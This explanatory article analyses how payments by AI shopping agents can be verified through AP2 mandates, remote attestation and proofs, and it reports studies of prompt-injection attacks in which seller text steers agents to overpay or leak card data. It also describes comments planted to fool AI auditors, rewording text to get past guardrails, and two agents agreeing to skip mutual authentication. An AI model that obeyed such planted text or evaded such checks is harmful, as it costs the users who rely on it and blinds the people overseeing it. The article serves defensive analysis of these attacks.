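The wholesaler would be even safer if it knew the principal's name, but any shop that learns the name can also keep a record of that person. Meunier and Major advise against giving individuals their own keys, because sites could use the keys to track and profile them. They prefer keys that stand for a company or a role, which let a site block an operator without identifying the customer.

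Visa and Mastercard do identify the customer. In Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, agents registered with either company can send a signed identity token with a request, and may add details of the customer's device, location or loyalty accounts. The merchant can use these to recognise a returning customer and apply a discount, or to charge the customer more. Mastercard lists personalised pricing among the benefits, and a wholesaler that knows what the office manager's employer paid last year can better judge how much to ask this time.

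Mastercard also warns of tracking across merchants. If a pharmacy and a bookshop receive the same identifier or email address, they can combine their records of one person. To prevent this, Mastercard says merchants should use the identifiers only for their intended purpose, but a shop that has the data can break that rule without the customer noticing. Visa says an agent can, with the customer's consent, pass on email addresses and phone numbers in the query parameters of a web address. Web servers often log full web addresses, so this information can end up where nobody thought to protect it.

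In most purchases the wholesaler does not immediately need the principal's name. A card company or other registrar could check who the principal is, confirm to the wholesaler that it has done so, and reveal the name only if there is a dispute, so the wholesaler would still have somebody to pursue over unpaid chairs. But the registrar would learn which shops each of its customers buys from, as card companies largely do already.

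## Signed mandates: proving what the user authorised

The operator's signature on the chair order shows the wholesaler whose agent sent it, but not whether the office manager asked for chairs. To show that, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates that record what she approved. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards.

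Each purchase needs two mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the money, so they don't need to learn what the office manager bought.

### Approving a purchase in advance

The office manager approves mandates on a *trusted surface*, a screen that shows her what she is about to sign. No language model may run it, so a prompt injection can't talk the screen into showing her something else. If she is there at checkout, she sees the finished order and approves *closed* mandates, which cover that order only. If she would rather get on with her day, she approves *open* mandates, which set limits, and the agent closes them later. AP2's *Agent Authorization* and the main specification describe the second route, which for the chairs would go as follows:

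1. The agent drafts the open mandates: 40 chairs, at most $6,000, from any of three named wholesalers. It also has to repeat back to her what it thinks she wants.
2. The trusted surface shows her the drafts. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the agent receives signed copies. Each contains the agent's public key and, preferably, a short expiry time.
3. The agent goes shopping. The wholesaler it chooses signs the finished checkout, with the items, prices and total.
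4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own secret key.
5. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the *credential provider*, such as a wallet company, which checks the signatures and limits before releasing a payment credential for the order.
6. It sends the Checkout Mandates and the payment credential to the wholesaler, which makes its own checks and charges the card. The wholesaler and its payment processor return signed receipts.

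The limits in an open mandate are called constraints. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines constraints on the amount, the payee, the card and the payment date, as well as a total budget for repeated purchases. A verifier that receives a constraint it doesn't recognise must treat it as failed, so outdated software can't ignore a limit. In AP2's worked example, a user allows up to $200 for a pair of trainers in an open mandate that expires after an hour, and the agent buys them for $199.

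### What each binding prevents

Four of the five bindings below rely on hashes, and the other relies on the agent's key.

| Binding | In the chair purchase | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The closed Payment Mandate contains the hash of the signed checkout | The payment is good only for these 40 chairs at this price | Using a stolen mandate to pay for another order |
| The seller compares the hash in the Checkout Mandate with its latest signed checkout | If the price changes, the old approval no longer fits | Using an approval for a different checkout |
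| The open mandates contain the agent's public key | Only the holder of the agent's secret key can close them | Spending with a copied open mandate |
| Each closed mandate contains the hash of its open mandate | The $6,000 limit stays attached to the order | Pairing the order with a more generous open mandate |
| The open Payment Mandate contains the hash of the open Checkout Mandate | The $6,000 is for chairs | Spending the chair money on something else she has approved |

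The table leaves out one kind of reuse, in which a hijacked agent closes the same open mandate twice and orders $5,960 worth of chairs from each of two wholesalers. Under AP2's rules, the agent may not use the mandate again unless it has a signed receipt rejecting the first order. But AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* places this duty on the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model, the part an attacker is most likely to control. This may be a drafting slip, since the same passage requires the operator to protect the receipts from the model. Credential providers and card networks may reject the second order, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so the $6,000 limit depends on their record-keeping.

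### Who signs for the user

AP2 allows two ways of signing an open mandate. In the first, the office manager approves each mandate with a digital credential from an issuer the verifier trusts, such as her bank. This would stop the simplest card fraud, because a thief who has only a stolen card number lacks that credential.

In the second, the operator shows her the screen, records her approval and signs with its own key. This is easier to set up, but the wholesaler must trust the operator's claim that she approved anything, and a card thief using the same app would pass the same check. The operator must keep its key out of the agent's reach, which helps if the agent is hijacked but not if the operator is dishonest. AP2 lets a single company fill all five of its roles, from shopping agent to payment processor.

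### Limiting the damage

AP2 assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and that all language models and agents "MUST be considered potential attackers". It therefore relies on the constraints, rather than on keeping the agent honest, and these are supposed to ensure that the worst-case impacts of a bad choice are "strictly bounded". That assumption is sensible given how often injections still succeed against some models, but the bound can be quite loose.

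In the chair purchase, suppose one wholesaler on the approved list sells a chair for $149, delivery included, and another sells an equally good one for $110. The first puts a false claim on its product page that steers the agent towards its chair. The agent orders 40 of the $149 chairs for $5,960. The total is under $6,000, the wholesaler is on the list, the quantity is right, and every signature and hash is valid. Forty of the cheaper chairs would have cost $4,400, so the office manager's employer has lost $1,560.

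A restriction on item numbers could also have stopped the order. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lets a user restrict the goods to particular item numbers, but not to a price per item. The $149 chair passes if its number is on the list or if there is no list. A list with only the $110 chair would block it, but the office manager would then have had to choose the chair herself. The seller checks the item numbers, so a dishonest seller could skip the check, although the signed documents would later show that the goods didn't match.

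She could also lower the limit. The most she can overpay is the limit minus the price of the cheapest adequate chairs, or $6,000 − $4,400 = $1,600. A limit of $4,500 would reduce that to $100. But to set that limit, she would need to know that adequate chairs cost about $110 each, which is the sort of thing she wanted the agent to find out. Approving the finished order herself wouldn't necessarily help, because the trusted surface would show her 40 chairs at $149 and not the cheaper ones the agent passed over.

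### How often sellers can steer the agent

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested how easily a seller can do this. They ran Google's sample code for version 0.2 unmodified and added a malicious seller, who could write anything in the product descriptions but couldn't forge a signature. All the customers and cards were fictional. The seller tried three kinds of attack on the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models that the sample agents use.

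| Attack | What the seller's text contains | What goes wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | An instruction to look up somebody else's payment methods | The agent receives another customer's card details (a card's label, not its full number) | 90% of 50 trials |
| Branded Whisper | An instruction to alter the order | The signed order has an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | 56% of 50 trials |
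| Selection Whisper | A false claim about stock or about which product replaces which | The agent recommends the dearer product | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The first two rates come from the third round of wording. They were 32% and 14% in the first round, and the researchers raised them by rewriting the text, as a determined seller would. The 73.3% comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the successor to the samples' default model. The false claim worked on the default, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, only 23.3% of the time, so the upgrade made this problem worse.

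Selection Whisper, the attack in the chair example, worked on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tried, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Larger models did no better. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 61.9% once it could finish its answers. It had seemed immune at first because a length limit cut off its answers before they named a product. The attack succeeded 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

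All of these models are now behind the leading ones. Gemini 4 does very well on recent injection tests, according to the Gray Swan tracker, but resistance to instructions may not carry over to false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the seller's instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%) and acted on a false claim in 9 of 32 (28%). This is only a rough comparison because the two sets of scenarios differed, but a higher rate for false claims makes sense, since a model can learn to ignore any command on a product page but still needs some of the page's information about the product to shop. Opus 5 resisted by checking with the seller, proposing a third product or declining to recommend the unfamiliar brand.

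The study partly measures ordinary false advertising. A person might also believe that a chair was out of production, and the study has no human shoppers for comparison. But a human buyer who doubts a claim can look elsewhere in a minute, and most of the tested models evidently didn't.

The attack also got past the filters in a finished product, Google's consumer assistant. When the assistant fetched a page containing a false claim, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. It did so in none of the 12 trials with a page that lacked the claim. The samples are small, but a difference between 0 and 12 out of 12 is unlikely to be chance. When the researchers pasted a false claim into the chat instead, the assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials.

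*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes an earlier and much smaller test, run in January on version 0.1. The agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, was always asked to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. When a product description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that product first in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 0 of 10 without the instruction. In a separate attack, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials. Ten trials are too few to estimate a rate precisely (2 out of 10 is compatible with anything from about 6% to 51%), but they show that an agent's choice can be manipulated even when the mandates are valid.

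### What constraints catch

Google's code for version 0.2 includes two kinds of sample shopping agent. The one for unattended purchases sets an amount limit and a list of payees. The one for purchases that the user confirms in person, which Louck and colleagues attacked, sets no constraints, and the software treats an empty list of constraints as satisfied. The user is supposed to look at the finished order, which reduces the risk, but a developer who starts from this sample and later drops the confirmation step will have no limits.

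Louck and colleagues tested those two constraints against successful attacks on 27 models from six organisations. The payee list rejected all 634 orders that sent the money to the wrong seller. An amount limit set at the requested price rejected all 534 orders with an inflated price. The same limit accepted all 597 orders with an unrequested extra item, because the total hadn't changed. A tight limit also rejected all 567 orders in which the seller had promoted a more expensive product, but a generous one, like the $6,000 for chairs, would let them through.

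The researchers also built a defence, A-VIP, with a separate check for each attack. Against Vault Whisper, the wallet retrieves payment details for the logged-in user's account instead of letting the agent name one. Against Branded Whisper, ordinary code records each product and price as the seller displays it and rejects an order that doesn't match. Neither check reads the seller's prose, so rewording the attack doesn't help. In the tests, the checks blocked no legitimate orders.

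These checks rejected none of the 68 orders that Selection Whisper had corrupted, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. A-VIP can catch such orders only by asking the user to confirm when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest match. This flagged all 68, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product where the user had given no budget. It interrupted none of the 8 where the user had given one.

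A-VIP treats a stated budget as approval to spend up to that amount, so it would let the office manager's $5,960 order through without asking her. Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget leaves the protection intact, but this can be true only of attacks that exceed the budget. A better rule would have the software ask her whenever the chosen chair costs, say, 20% more than the cheapest match, whatever the budget. The software would still have to judge whether a $110 chair is as good as a $149 one, and an attacker could try to influence that judgement too.

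In Vault Whisper, the agent looks up payment methods before there is an order, so there is not yet a mandate whose constraints anyone could check. A spending limit also doesn't restrict how much private data can be lost. Google accepted the attack as a moderate-severity bug and had assigned an engineer to it when the researchers wrote their paper.

### Limits that are wrong from the start

A strict check does not protect a user who signs the wrong limit. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, August 2026) is a broader analysis of version 0.2. It lists 48 threats, rates eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment, and includes five demonstrations that cover those eight.

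In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. The agent includes a second model meant to compare the draft mandate with the request, but somebody has loosened that model's instructions in an update. The seller claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copies this into the open mandate, and the second model accepts the seller's explanation. The trusted surface shows the user an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee, described as headroom for checkout, and the user approves. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

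Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface use ordinary code to compare the draft with the user's original limit, show the exact maximum, and refuse any draft whose maximum exceeds that limit. For the chairs, the office manager would type $6,000 into a field on the trusted surface rather than into the chat, a small inconvenience that would defeat this attack. The limit also needs protection from honest mistakes. AP2 defines it as a whole number of cents, but the short example next to the definition uses 100.50, presumably dollars. A developer who mixed up the two could set a limit a hundred times too high.

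Another demonstration concerns the wholesaler's side. A fraudster with a stolen card runs his own agent, which attaches to the payment a false risk score and a claim that the cardholder has already passed an extra security check. If the credential provider and the payment processor accept this data, they skip the check that would have caught him. AP2's specification describes these risk signals as coming from the trusted surface, but according to Aviv and colleagues, the reference code lets the agent fill them in and nobody verifies their source.

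No complete public deployment of AP2 existed when Aviv and colleagues did this work, so they built their own system and attacked it. Their demonstrations show that these failures can happen in a plausible system, but not how common they will be. Some of the attacks also need several things to go wrong together, as in the camera example.

### Evidence for disputes

After a purchase, an investigator can use the matching hashes in the Checkout Mandate, the Payment Mandate and their receipts to link these documents and reconstruct what each party approved. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the documents or how a bank can obtain them. A seller or operator may be slow to hand them over if they would weaken its case.

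Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and published in March 2026, is a signed record designed to prove what a customer authorised. It links the customer's verified identity, the exact instructions to the agent and the outcome of the transaction. Each party sees only the parts it needs, so the wholesaler can check that the office manager approved the order without reading everything else she told her agent. The record is still at version 0.1 and can accompany purchases made through AP2 and several other protocols.

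How much this evidence helps depends on the complaint. If the office manager asked for 40 chairs and the wholesaler shipped and charged for 60, the record proves her right. If she denies having ordered any chairs, the record supports the wholesaler, though in the version where the operator signs for her, it shows only that the operator recorded an approval. If a false claim steered her agent to the $149 chair, the record shows that she authorised up to $6,000 and the agent spent $5,960, which would count against her even though she was cheated.

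In that case she needs proof of the false claim, and neither mandate contains the seller's product description. The operator could save every page its agent reads, but the wholesaler might reply that the operator had made up the page. A seller's signature on its product descriptions would settle that argument, though it would require storing a lot of text for every purchase.

### When a bounded loss is acceptable

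Defenders of AP2's approach can fairly reply that no payment system prevents every bad purchase. Companies give employees cards with spending limits and accept that some will overpay for chairs. A capped loss is probably better than making the office manager check every offer, since her time also costs money, provided that the limit is close to the normal price, the firm can afford the difference, and the purchase happens only once.

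The reply is weaker when the same agent buys something every week. Suppose it orders office supplies that should cost $150, under a limit of $200 per order, and a seller steers it into paying $195. Nobody investigates a $45 overpayment, but over a year the overpayments come to $2,340, more than the loss on the chairs. AP2's budget constraint helps here if the credential provider keeps a running total. With a yearly budget of $7,800 (52 weeks at $150), the money would run out after 40 orders and somebody would have to ask why. By then the firm would have overpaid by $1,800.

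A budget protects one customer at a time, but a seller can steer many customers' agents with the same sentence. In another invented case, 100,000 agents read a false claim that adds $5 to an order when it works. If the agents run on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where the claim works 73.3% of the time, the seller gains about $367,000. If they run on Claude Opus 5, where it works 1.2% of the time, the seller gains $6,000. Every customer stays within every limit in both cases, so the total depends far more on the choice of model than on the mandates. No single customer would notice a missing $5. The operator sees thousands of purchases and could check whether its agents keep choosing one seller's more expensive products, but it has little reason to do so if it earns a commission from that seller.

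## Remote attestation: proving which program is running

Remote attestation is meant to show the wholesaler which program sent the order for 40 chairs, which neither the operator's signature nor the office manager's mandate can show. It uses a hash that comes from the processor rather than from the agent.

Remote attestation requires a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that shields a program from the machine's owner and can report what it loaded. The administrator of an ordinary server can read and change everything that runs on it, but a TEE encrypts the program's memory and keeps the administrator out. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that most phones already contain a TEE, for example to protect face-recognition data, and that Intel and AMD now build TEEs into server processors. Intel's SGX shields a single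 program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. NVIDIA offers similar protection on the chips that run large AI models.

### One attestation exchange

Suppose the operator runs the buyer's agent in a TEE. When the program starts, it creates a pair of keys there, and the secret key never leaves. The wholesaler's server then checks the agent as follows:

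1. The wholesaler sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The agent's program passes this number to the processor, along with the hash of its public key.
3. The processor adds the *measurement*, a hash of the code and configuration that it computed while loading the program. It signs the whole report with a key tied to the chip.
4. The wholesaler checks the signature and the chain of certificates behind it, which leads from the chip's key to the chip maker's own. It also checks that the maker hasn't withdrawn any of the certificates.
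5. It compares the measurement with the value it expects for the approved agent.
6. It confirms that the report contains its random number, and that the other end of its encrypted connection holds the secret key that matches the public key in the report.

In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) tie reports to a key in this way. They also tell verifiers to reject machines with outdated built-in software or with features known to be risky.

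Each check blocks a different trick.

| Check | What a dishonest operator could do without it |
|---|---|
| Fresh random number | Resend a genuine report from last month, before it changed the agent |
| Measurement by the processor | Let an altered agent supply the approved agent's hash |
| Hardware signature | Write the report itself |
| Maker's certificates | Sign the report with an invented key, or with a stolen one that the maker has since disowned |
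| Expected value | Run any program it likes on genuine hardware |
| Link to the connection | Run the approved agent on one machine to obtain reports while a different program does the negotiating |

Without the last check, which is easy to overlook, the operator could keep the approved agent idling in a TEE and forward the wholesaler's random number to it. The report would be genuine and fresh, but it would describe a program that took no part in the chair transaction.

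Ordinary code should make these checks, rather than the wholesaler's language model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites an experiment in which two agents were told to authenticate each other. In one run, they agreed that only one of them would be checked.

### What a valid report establishes

If all six steps succeed, the wholesaler knows that genuine hardware loaded a program with this measurement and that the program is at the other end of the connection. This is very useful for ordinary code. For example, a proven payment check protects the office manager only if the operator's server is running it, and attestation can show that it is. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that if a program's steps are completely fixed, attesting the code amounts to attesting its behaviour. But a language model's steps depend on what it reads, so attesting an agent's code doesn't amount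 to attesting the agent's behaviour.

Suppose a seller offers adequate chairs for $110, and its product page contains hidden text instructing AI buyers to add a $30 safety inspection for each chair. The attested agent reads the page, orders the inspections and pays $5,600 instead of $4,400. The payment check allows this because the total is below $6,000. If the office manager requests a new report, she gets the same measurement as before, because the page changed the model's input and not the program. A TEE can help an agent fetch pages only from approved sites, but as Allen and colleagues point out, an approved site can carry text from untrusted users, and the TEE can't detect that the text is malicious.

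The basic measurement also covers only what the processor loaded at the start, so it misses any tool the agent may download later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes systems that log the hash of each file a virtual machine uses and protect the log from tampering, so a verifier can check later additions too. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the set of tools at the start, so that one report covers them all. They add that tools that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, such as one that reads customer records and one that sends email.

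A host can also interfere with an attested agent's memory without being able to read it. In a *rollback attack*, the host stops the program and restarts it from an older saved state. If the host rolls the buyer's agent back to the minute before it ordered the chairs, the agent may order another 40 because it has no record of the first order. Allen and colleagues describe defences in which TEEs on several machines jointly track the latest state, so that one host can't restore an old one without detection. Some designs use a blockchain for this, but researchers have found that the connection to the blockchain is often flawed.

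For many agents, the largest gap in attestation is the model. If the operator rents its model from an AI company, the measurement covers the code that calls the company's API but not the model itself. This is one reason Grigor and colleagues conclude that TEEs alone are not sufficient for today's API-based agents.

### The problem of secret code

The wholesaler can compare measurements only if it knows which one to expect. It can build the program and compute that measurement itself if the operator has published the source code and the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same source always produces an identical program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes this for the routers that pass customers' requests to AI companies. It adds a public log in which the operator must enter each release, so an operator can't give one customer a special version without leaving a public trace.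 Somebody still has to read the code, and the audit "rests on review rather than proof". A router's code is small enough for one user or a coding agent to check.

A trading agent is usually larger, and its operator wants to keep it secret, so the operator can give the wholesaler only the measurement. The wholesaler can then confirm that a program with this measurement is running, and that it is the same one as last week, but not what the program does. Imamura traces this objection to a 2004 paper by Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble, who argued that verifiers care about a program's properties, which its measurement doesn't reveal. Private Cloud Compute, Apple's attested service for AI requests, has the same gap. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and Breckenridge and colleagues note that users must trust Apple's own audit of the rest.

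### Certifying a build and an audit

Imamura's solution uses two more TEEs. Suppose the office manager wants to know whether her agent contains a rule that favours wholesalers that pay the operator a commission. The operator says it doesn't but refuses to show her the code. They could proceed like this:

1. The operator sends its secret source code to an *attestable builder*, a public program in a TEE. The builder turns the source into a finished program and issues a certificate that links the source's hash to the finished program's measurement.
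2. The operator sends the same source code to an *attestable auditor*, another public program in a TEE. The auditor runs a stated set of tests and issues a certificate that links the source's hash to the results.
3. The operator installs the finished program on its server and sends both certificates to the office manager.
4. Her software carries out an ordinary attestation exchange with the running agent and obtains its measurement.
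5. It checks that genuine TEEs signed both certificates, and that those TEEs were running the public builder and the public auditor. It can compute the expected measurements of both, because their code isn't secret.
6. It checks that the running agent's measurement matches the one in the build certificate, and that both certificates contain the same source hash and the same build settings.

This gives her an unbroken chain:

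*running agent → measurement → source hash → audit results*.

She never sees the source code or the finished program. The measurements don't match if the operator has a clean version audited and then runs another, and the source hashes don't match if it builds one version and has another audited. The "source" can include the agent's instructions, which matters because an operator could write a commission rule there in plain English. It can even be a model's weights, and the audit might then test how well the model resists prompt injection.

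The idea of an attestable build comes from a 2025 paper by Daniel Hugenroth and colleagues. Imamura added the audit and the method of joining the certificates. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the TEEs, but Imamura considers them impractical for work as heavy as building software or running an AI audit.

The chain doesn't protect against a corrupted compiler inside the builder, which is one reason the builder has to be public. It also misses code that the agent gets from the server while running, unless the server's attestation covers that code. Only part of the system exists so far. Imamura's prototype issues audit certificates for Python scripts, using a syntax check and Bandit, a tool that searches for common security mistakes. Bandit wouldn't help the office manager, because a rule that favours certain sellers can be free of such mistakes.

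### How far to trust an automated audit

An audit certificate can contain very different kinds of evidence. A formal proof that the auditor has checked holds under its stated assumptions, while a test with random inputs shows only that nothing failed during that run. Neither method suits a vague question such as whether the agent treats sellers fairly, so Imamura suggests that a language model could read the code, as do Breckenridge and colleagues.

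In a demonstration by Breckenridge and colleagues, a model inspected a toy web server inside a TEE. It found two realistic flaws that looked planted: a password-like key written into the code and a weakness that let outsiders send commands to the database. The researchers left attacks on such audits to future work. Allen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, list the reliability of these audits as an open question, especially when the code is written to fool the auditor.

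In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), an AI auditor answered questions about the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The questions for each paper included whether the code implemented the system in the paper and whether it had produced the results. Five answers were unexpected, but they seemed justified when Rowstron inspected them. When Rowstron paired each set of code with the wrong paper, the auditor correctly answered no every time.

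The other three questions were more subjective: whether the code seemed complete and tested, whether it was of production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. They had little to do with which paper the system received, yet 18 of their 63 answers (29%) changed between the two runs. Rowstron's figure of less than 20% is correct, but it covers all 105 answers. The experiment used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and newer models may answer more consistently. It also only emulated the TEE, which shouldn't affect the answers.

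Unsteady answers give a dishonest operator an opening, because Imamura's scheme lets a developer run many audits and show only the favourable ones. If a program with a commission rule passes an AI audit 10% of the time, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is

*1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%*.

Imamura advises verifiers to specify which audits they require. This prevents an operator from choosing an easy test, but the operator could still repeat a hard one until it passes. It would help if the auditor recorded every run, including the failures, in a public log.

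More seriously, the code in Rowstron's experiment came from researchers who had no reason to deceive the auditor. A dishonest operator could write a comment in its source code telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that this may produce a false pass and relies on the evidence in a record the operator has to sign, which includes the hash of each file the auditor read. The record would help in court, but the office manager would see only a pass and would have no particular reason to sue.

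Answers to audit questions can also leak secrets. Rowstron caps an audit at about 40 questions with four possible answers each, which reveals at most 80 bits, too few to recover a long cryptographic key. But if a buyer could have the wholesaler's selling agent audited, seven yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the lowest price it would accept, if that price were a whole number of dollars between $100 and $200. An operator would need to restrict what people may ask as well as how often.

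### Proving that a guardrail ran

An operator can put a public program around its secret agent instead of auditing the agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *guardrail*, a program that screens what an agent receives, does or writes. The TEE first loads and measures an open-source program that contains the guardrail. That program then loads the secret agent and passes every message through the guardrail. For each answer, the TEE signs a report that includes the guardrail program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the answer. Anyone can use the report to check that this guardrail ran before this answer came out, without seeing the agent's instructions.

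The researchers built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a cloud service that isolates programs and attests to which program is running. They altered the guardrail 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times, and verification correctly failed every time. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect these changes, so the tests mainly confirm that the researchers built the system correctly.

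Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Jin and colleagues give an average of 34%, which matches the two measurements on one of their datasets, but the average of all four measurements is 30%. Each attestation report took another tenth of a second to produce, and the user needed about 5 milliseconds to check it. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8, because the enclave has to hold everything in memory. That is 18.5 times as much, but a business that sells chairs in bulk could afford it.

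Jin and colleagues warn that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". One reason is that guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, which they used to screen for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. A fact-checking guardrail caught 81% of false claims. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious operator can also download a copy and reword a false claim until the guardrail lets it through.

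The secret agent might also bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest letting the operator add only text, such as instructions, and no code. Users must also trust Amazon to measure the program correctly, and decide whether to trust the outside companies whose models the agent calls.

Most of these objections are weaker if the guardrail is an exact rule in ordinary code. A check that rejects payments above $6,000 has no error rate, and nobody can get past it by rewording an order. The office manager could get proof that this check ran on her agent's order without the operator revealing anything else. A seller could still talk her agent into a bad purchase for $5,900.

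### Trust in the chip and its keeper

Remote attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Someone who extracts the key from one genuine chip can sign a report with any measurement, whatever program is running. The report will pass every check until the chip's maker finds out and withdraws the certificate.

Researchers have extracted such keys with cheap equipment. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, an attack published in September 2025 on Intel's SGX in machines with older DDR4 memory. It took less than 45 minutes and under $1,000 of hardware. The researchers used a forged report to join a cryptocurrency project's test network and received one of its most important secrets. A month later, many of the same researchers published TEE.fail, which works on newer machines with DDR5 memory at a similar cost. SecurityWeek reports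 that it affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and that attackers can also use the stolen keys to compromise NVIDIA's protection for AI chips. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, lists another low-cost physical attack, Battering RAM.

These attacks require physical access to the machine, and TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Both would be difficult for a remote attacker to get, but a dishonest operator with its own servers already has them, and such an operator is one of the parties that attestation is supposed to guard against.

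The chip makers reply that they never promised to stop physical attacks. In its notice on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it doesn't plan a fix because such attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Intel also published an advisory. Allen and colleagues explain that the makers accepted this weakness in exchange for speed and capacity. The original SGX had stronger memory protection, but the newer server designs use simpler encryption that can cover terabytes of memory. TEE.fail exploits the fact that this encryption turns identical data into identical encrypted data.

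AMD's position is reasonable for a machine in a guarded data centre, but it doesn't cover attacks that use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which also leads to forged reports. As the title suggests, a verifier can't be sure that a machine is secure just because its report shows the latest updates. The researchers told AMD about one part of the attack in January 2026 and another in April. AMD acknowledged the first part, asked the researchers to keep it confidential until May 12, and issued a security brief.

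A verifier can reduce these risks by taking the machine's location into account. Imamura recommends running the builder and auditor at a neutral company with no reason to cheat either side, such as a large cloud provider. The same advice makes sense for the agent itself. Allen and colleagues describe recent work that adds evidence that the machine is registered and in a secure data centre. The verifier then has to trust the cloud provider as well as the chip maker. In the prototype by Breckenridge and colleagues, for example, Google signs the report that the verifier receives, so the verifier relies on Google to report accurately what Intel's hardware measured.

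*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) suggests supporting both Intel and AMD, so that a failure at one company doesn't invalidate reports from the other's hardware. This would help against a corrupt supplier or a flaw in one company's design, but less against physical attacks, since TEE.fail worked on both companies' hardware.

No check by the wholesaler can rule out a dishonest chip maker. Allen and colleagues point out that a maker working with a spy agency could issue valid reports for a fake TEE, and nothing in the system would reveal it. A seller of office chairs can probably ignore this risk, but it may matter when an agent trades for a government.

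### Cost and current use

Running a large model in a TEE no longer slows it much. On NVIDIA's H100 chips, Allen and colleagues report a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the AI chip. A larger model spends more of its time computing, so encryption slows it less. The much greater slowdown that Jin and colleagues measured came from a different set-up, in which the enclave had to send its requests to outside models through extra layers of software.

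Several companies sell access to models that run in TEEs, including NEAR AI, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes. According to Allen and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure offers such access as a preview, and Anthropic has published a design. Customers mostly use these services to hide their prompts from the company running the model. An operator could also use one to close part of the gap left by a rented model, since the service can attest to the software and model that answer the operator's requests.

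Attestation of whole agents is still mostly at the research stage. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe one design, the Trusted Agent Platform, which runs several agents inside one protected virtual machine, extends the protection to the AI chip and keeps a tamper-evident record of every tool call. They recommend a four-phase plan in which companies leave hardware attestation until the later phases, after listing their agents, making someone responsible for each and replacing shared passwords. Mastercard's requirements for certified agents don't include attestation. A wholesaler that asked for an attestation report with every order today would probably receive very few orders from agents.

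## Proofs and transcripts: showing what was computed or received

Remote attestation relies on a chip that a dishonest operator may be able to attack. Three other methods don't depend on the host's hardware. The operator can attach a mathematical proof to an agent's answer, someone else can repeat part of the work, or a third party can certify what the agent received from a website or an AI company.

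### Proving a computation without revealing it

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the operator could convince the wholesaler that a particular program produced a particular message while keeping the program secret. Grigor and colleagues define the properties such a proof needs:

- *Completeness*: if the program really produced the message, the verifier accepts the proof.
- *Soundness*: if it didn't, the operator has practically no chance of making a proof that passes.
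- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.

For a language model, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The operator publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It does this once per model.
2. The model receives a prompt and produces an answer.
3. A separate program, the prover, repeats the calculation, records every intermediate number, and writes the whole thing as equations.
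4. The prover produces a proof that the equations hold for the committed weights, this prompt and this answer.
5. The wholesaler checks the proof. It needs the answer, the commitment to the weights, and either the prompt or a commitment to that too.

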